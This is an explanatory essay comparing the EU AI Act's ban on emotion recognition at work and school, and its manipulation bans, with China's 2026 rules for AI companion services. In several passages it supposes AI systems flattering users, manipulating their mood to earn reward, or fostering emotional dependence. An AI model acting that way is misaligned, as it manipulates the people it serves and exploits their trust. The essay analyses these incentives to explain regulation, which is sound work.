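Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whatever the system's utility function. A school whose AI tutor used a webcam to detect pupils' frustration would normally break this rule, even if the tutor then gave excellent hints.

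The European Commission's guidelines narrow the ban. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text without biometric data, or physical states such as pain and fatigue. A call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, but according to the law firm Wiggin, the Act prohibits a system that infers that an employee is angry with a customer.

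Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the guidelines also distinguish detecting a smile from concluding that the person is happy, and count only the second as emotion recognition. An assistant that counts smiles without drawing conclusions from them might therefore fall outside the ban, although it has the strongest incentive to flatter. A language model trained on emotion scores from text would also fall outside it.

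Elsewhere, the Act treats emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk and requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. Anyone who uses such a system must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

A separate ban applies in any setting to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect. Flattery that only pleases the user would rarely meet this test, but a false reassurance that led someone to lose her work permit might. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distortion and harm.

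An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months (National Law Review). The bans had applied since February 2025 (CMS, 2026), and the core transparency duties kept their original date (Stephenson Harwood, *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI*, 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| **Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education** | 2 February 2025 |
| **Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities** | 2 February 2025 |
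| **Duty to tell people about emotion recognition** | 2 August 2026 |
| **High-risk duties for other emotion recognition** | 2 December 2027 |

### What China's rules require

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that simulate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless they provide that kind of interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

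According to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), China's draft rules would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. The final text, reproduced in full in Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), drops that general duty. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. If a provider finds that a user is having extreme emotional swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows signs of a life-threatening crisis such as self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact.

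A provider can't do this reliably unless it can recognise extreme states, and Article 23 includes that ability in the required safety assessment. But the rules don't require a continuous mood score for every user.

They also bar services from aiming to control users' psychology, addict them or replace their social contact (Article 10). Article 8 bans excessive pandering that makes users emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. These provisions come closer than the EU's emotion-recognition ban to regulating the utility function itself. Fines are modest, at up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation harms somebody's life or health, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

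The rules also require providers to get a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from her conversations, unless other laws provide otherwise. The draft had required consent for all interaction data. Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften that requirement because companies rely on the data.

### A duty to infer and a ban on inferring

The EU ban removes the agent's reading of the emotion from the influence diagram, so the tutor can't respond to the reading or earn utility from it. But the tutor's actions still affect how students feel, and if frustrated students practise less, a tutor rewarded for practice has an incentive to influence their mood. The ban does protect people from having their emotions read, which is valuable in itself.

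China's duty, by contrast, requires the provider to recognise certain states and respond in a prescribed way, much like a utility function over how well the response fits the user's state, but only in extreme cases. A service complies by producing calming content, whether or not the user then feels calm, so the duty alone doesn't reward it for her later mood or smile.

The duty requires the provider to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If missing somebody in extreme distress is 49 times as bad as sending a needless calming message, the service should send the message whenever the probability of distress exceeds 2%. Contacting a guardian needlessly is more harmful, so it calls for a higher threshold. Either way, the provider has to examine the conversations of many users who are fine and find the few who aren't. A school that follows the EU ban avoids that surveillance, but its tutor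 will miss some frustrated pupils who don't ask for help.
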